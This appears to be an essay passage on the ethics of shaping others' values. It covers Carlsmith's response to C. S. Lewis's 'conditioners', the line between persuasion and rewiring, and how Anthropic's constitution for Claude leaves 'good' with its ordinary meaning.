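It is harder to justify a decision about someone else's values than one about your own. Carlsmith discusses this in an essay on *The Abolition of Man* (1943), in which the Christian writer C. S. Lewis imagined a generation with enough scientific power to decide what all its descendants would value. He called the few who made the decision "the conditioners". He believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and compared parents who accept it to old birds teaching young ones to fly, because they answer to the same law as their children. The conditioners no longer believe in the Tao, and they treat people as a poultry-keeper treats chickens. He wrote that "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge", so the conditioners can't ask whether it is their duty to preserve the sense of duty.

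This is the same objection to *M*, now with the future of humanity at stake. Carlsmith answers it much as Yudkowsky would. Someone who could make herself love rocks and cruelty can consider the idea and refuse because she doesn't want the world of rocks and cruelty that would result. She is using her values to judge those same values, but she is confused only if she thinks she is judging them by something else. Carlsmith also points out that C. S. Lewis gives no advice to people who find that there is no Tao, and that the fear of being a tyrant is not evidence that the Tao exists.

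However, Carlsmith thinks C. S. Lewis identified a real difficulty in saying how moral argument differs from conditioning if there is no common standard. You can help a paperclip maximiser see which plan makes more paperclips, but persuading it to value happiness looks like altering it to suit yourself. You also can't always limit yourself to changes that people would endorse by their own values. A small child has no settled view about whether generosity is a virtue, so parents who teach her to share are partly creating the person who will later approve of it.

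Carlsmith responds by distinguishing kinds of influence. Creating Bob, who will love joy, instead of Alice, who would have loved paperclips, is different from breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain. Someone foreseeing Bob's choices doesn't make him less free, since those choices still come from his own reasoning. With people who already exist, Carlsmith thinks it matters whether they consent, whether they understand the influence, and whether it works through arguments or directly on their neurons. He would let a stranger try to convert him with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his brain. He adds that current methods of training AI systems repeatedly adjust the network directly, so they may be closer to rewiring Alice than to creating Bob.

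Carlsmith allows exceptions for defence. He thinks it would be permissible to shoot a Nazi with a dart that made him permanently kind, if that were the only way to stop him from shooting five children. Firing the same dart at a law-abiding neighbour who stacks boxes of paperclips in her own yard would be quite different. The dart is justified because the Nazi is about to commit murder, not merely because his values differ from ours. This distinction is helpful and doesn't depend on the Tao, but it is itself a moral judgment, so a conditioner who ranked outcomes differently could reject it without making any mistake of fact or logic.

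In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character it wanted its AI model Claude to have. The constitution gives "good" and "ethical" no special definition. Anthropic says it means whatever these words ordinarily mean, with whatever status the correct metaethics gives them. It notes that this is simplest if ordinary moral talk refers to something definite that is the same for every speaker. But it allows that the truth may be more complicated, and doesn't try to settle the matter. People can try to be good without settling it first, and Anthropic thinks Claude can too.

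The constitution's use of the word "good" avoids the fault in the machine that was told to do what its programmer wanted, because changing what Anthropic wants doesn't change what "good" means. It resembles passing on a question that an ordinary calculator can't print out. If "good" has one definite meaning, the constitution refers to that meaning without anyone having to write it down. But if the word doesn't settle which of several rankings it means, neither does the instruction, and whoever trains the model will still have to choose one, perhaps without noticing.
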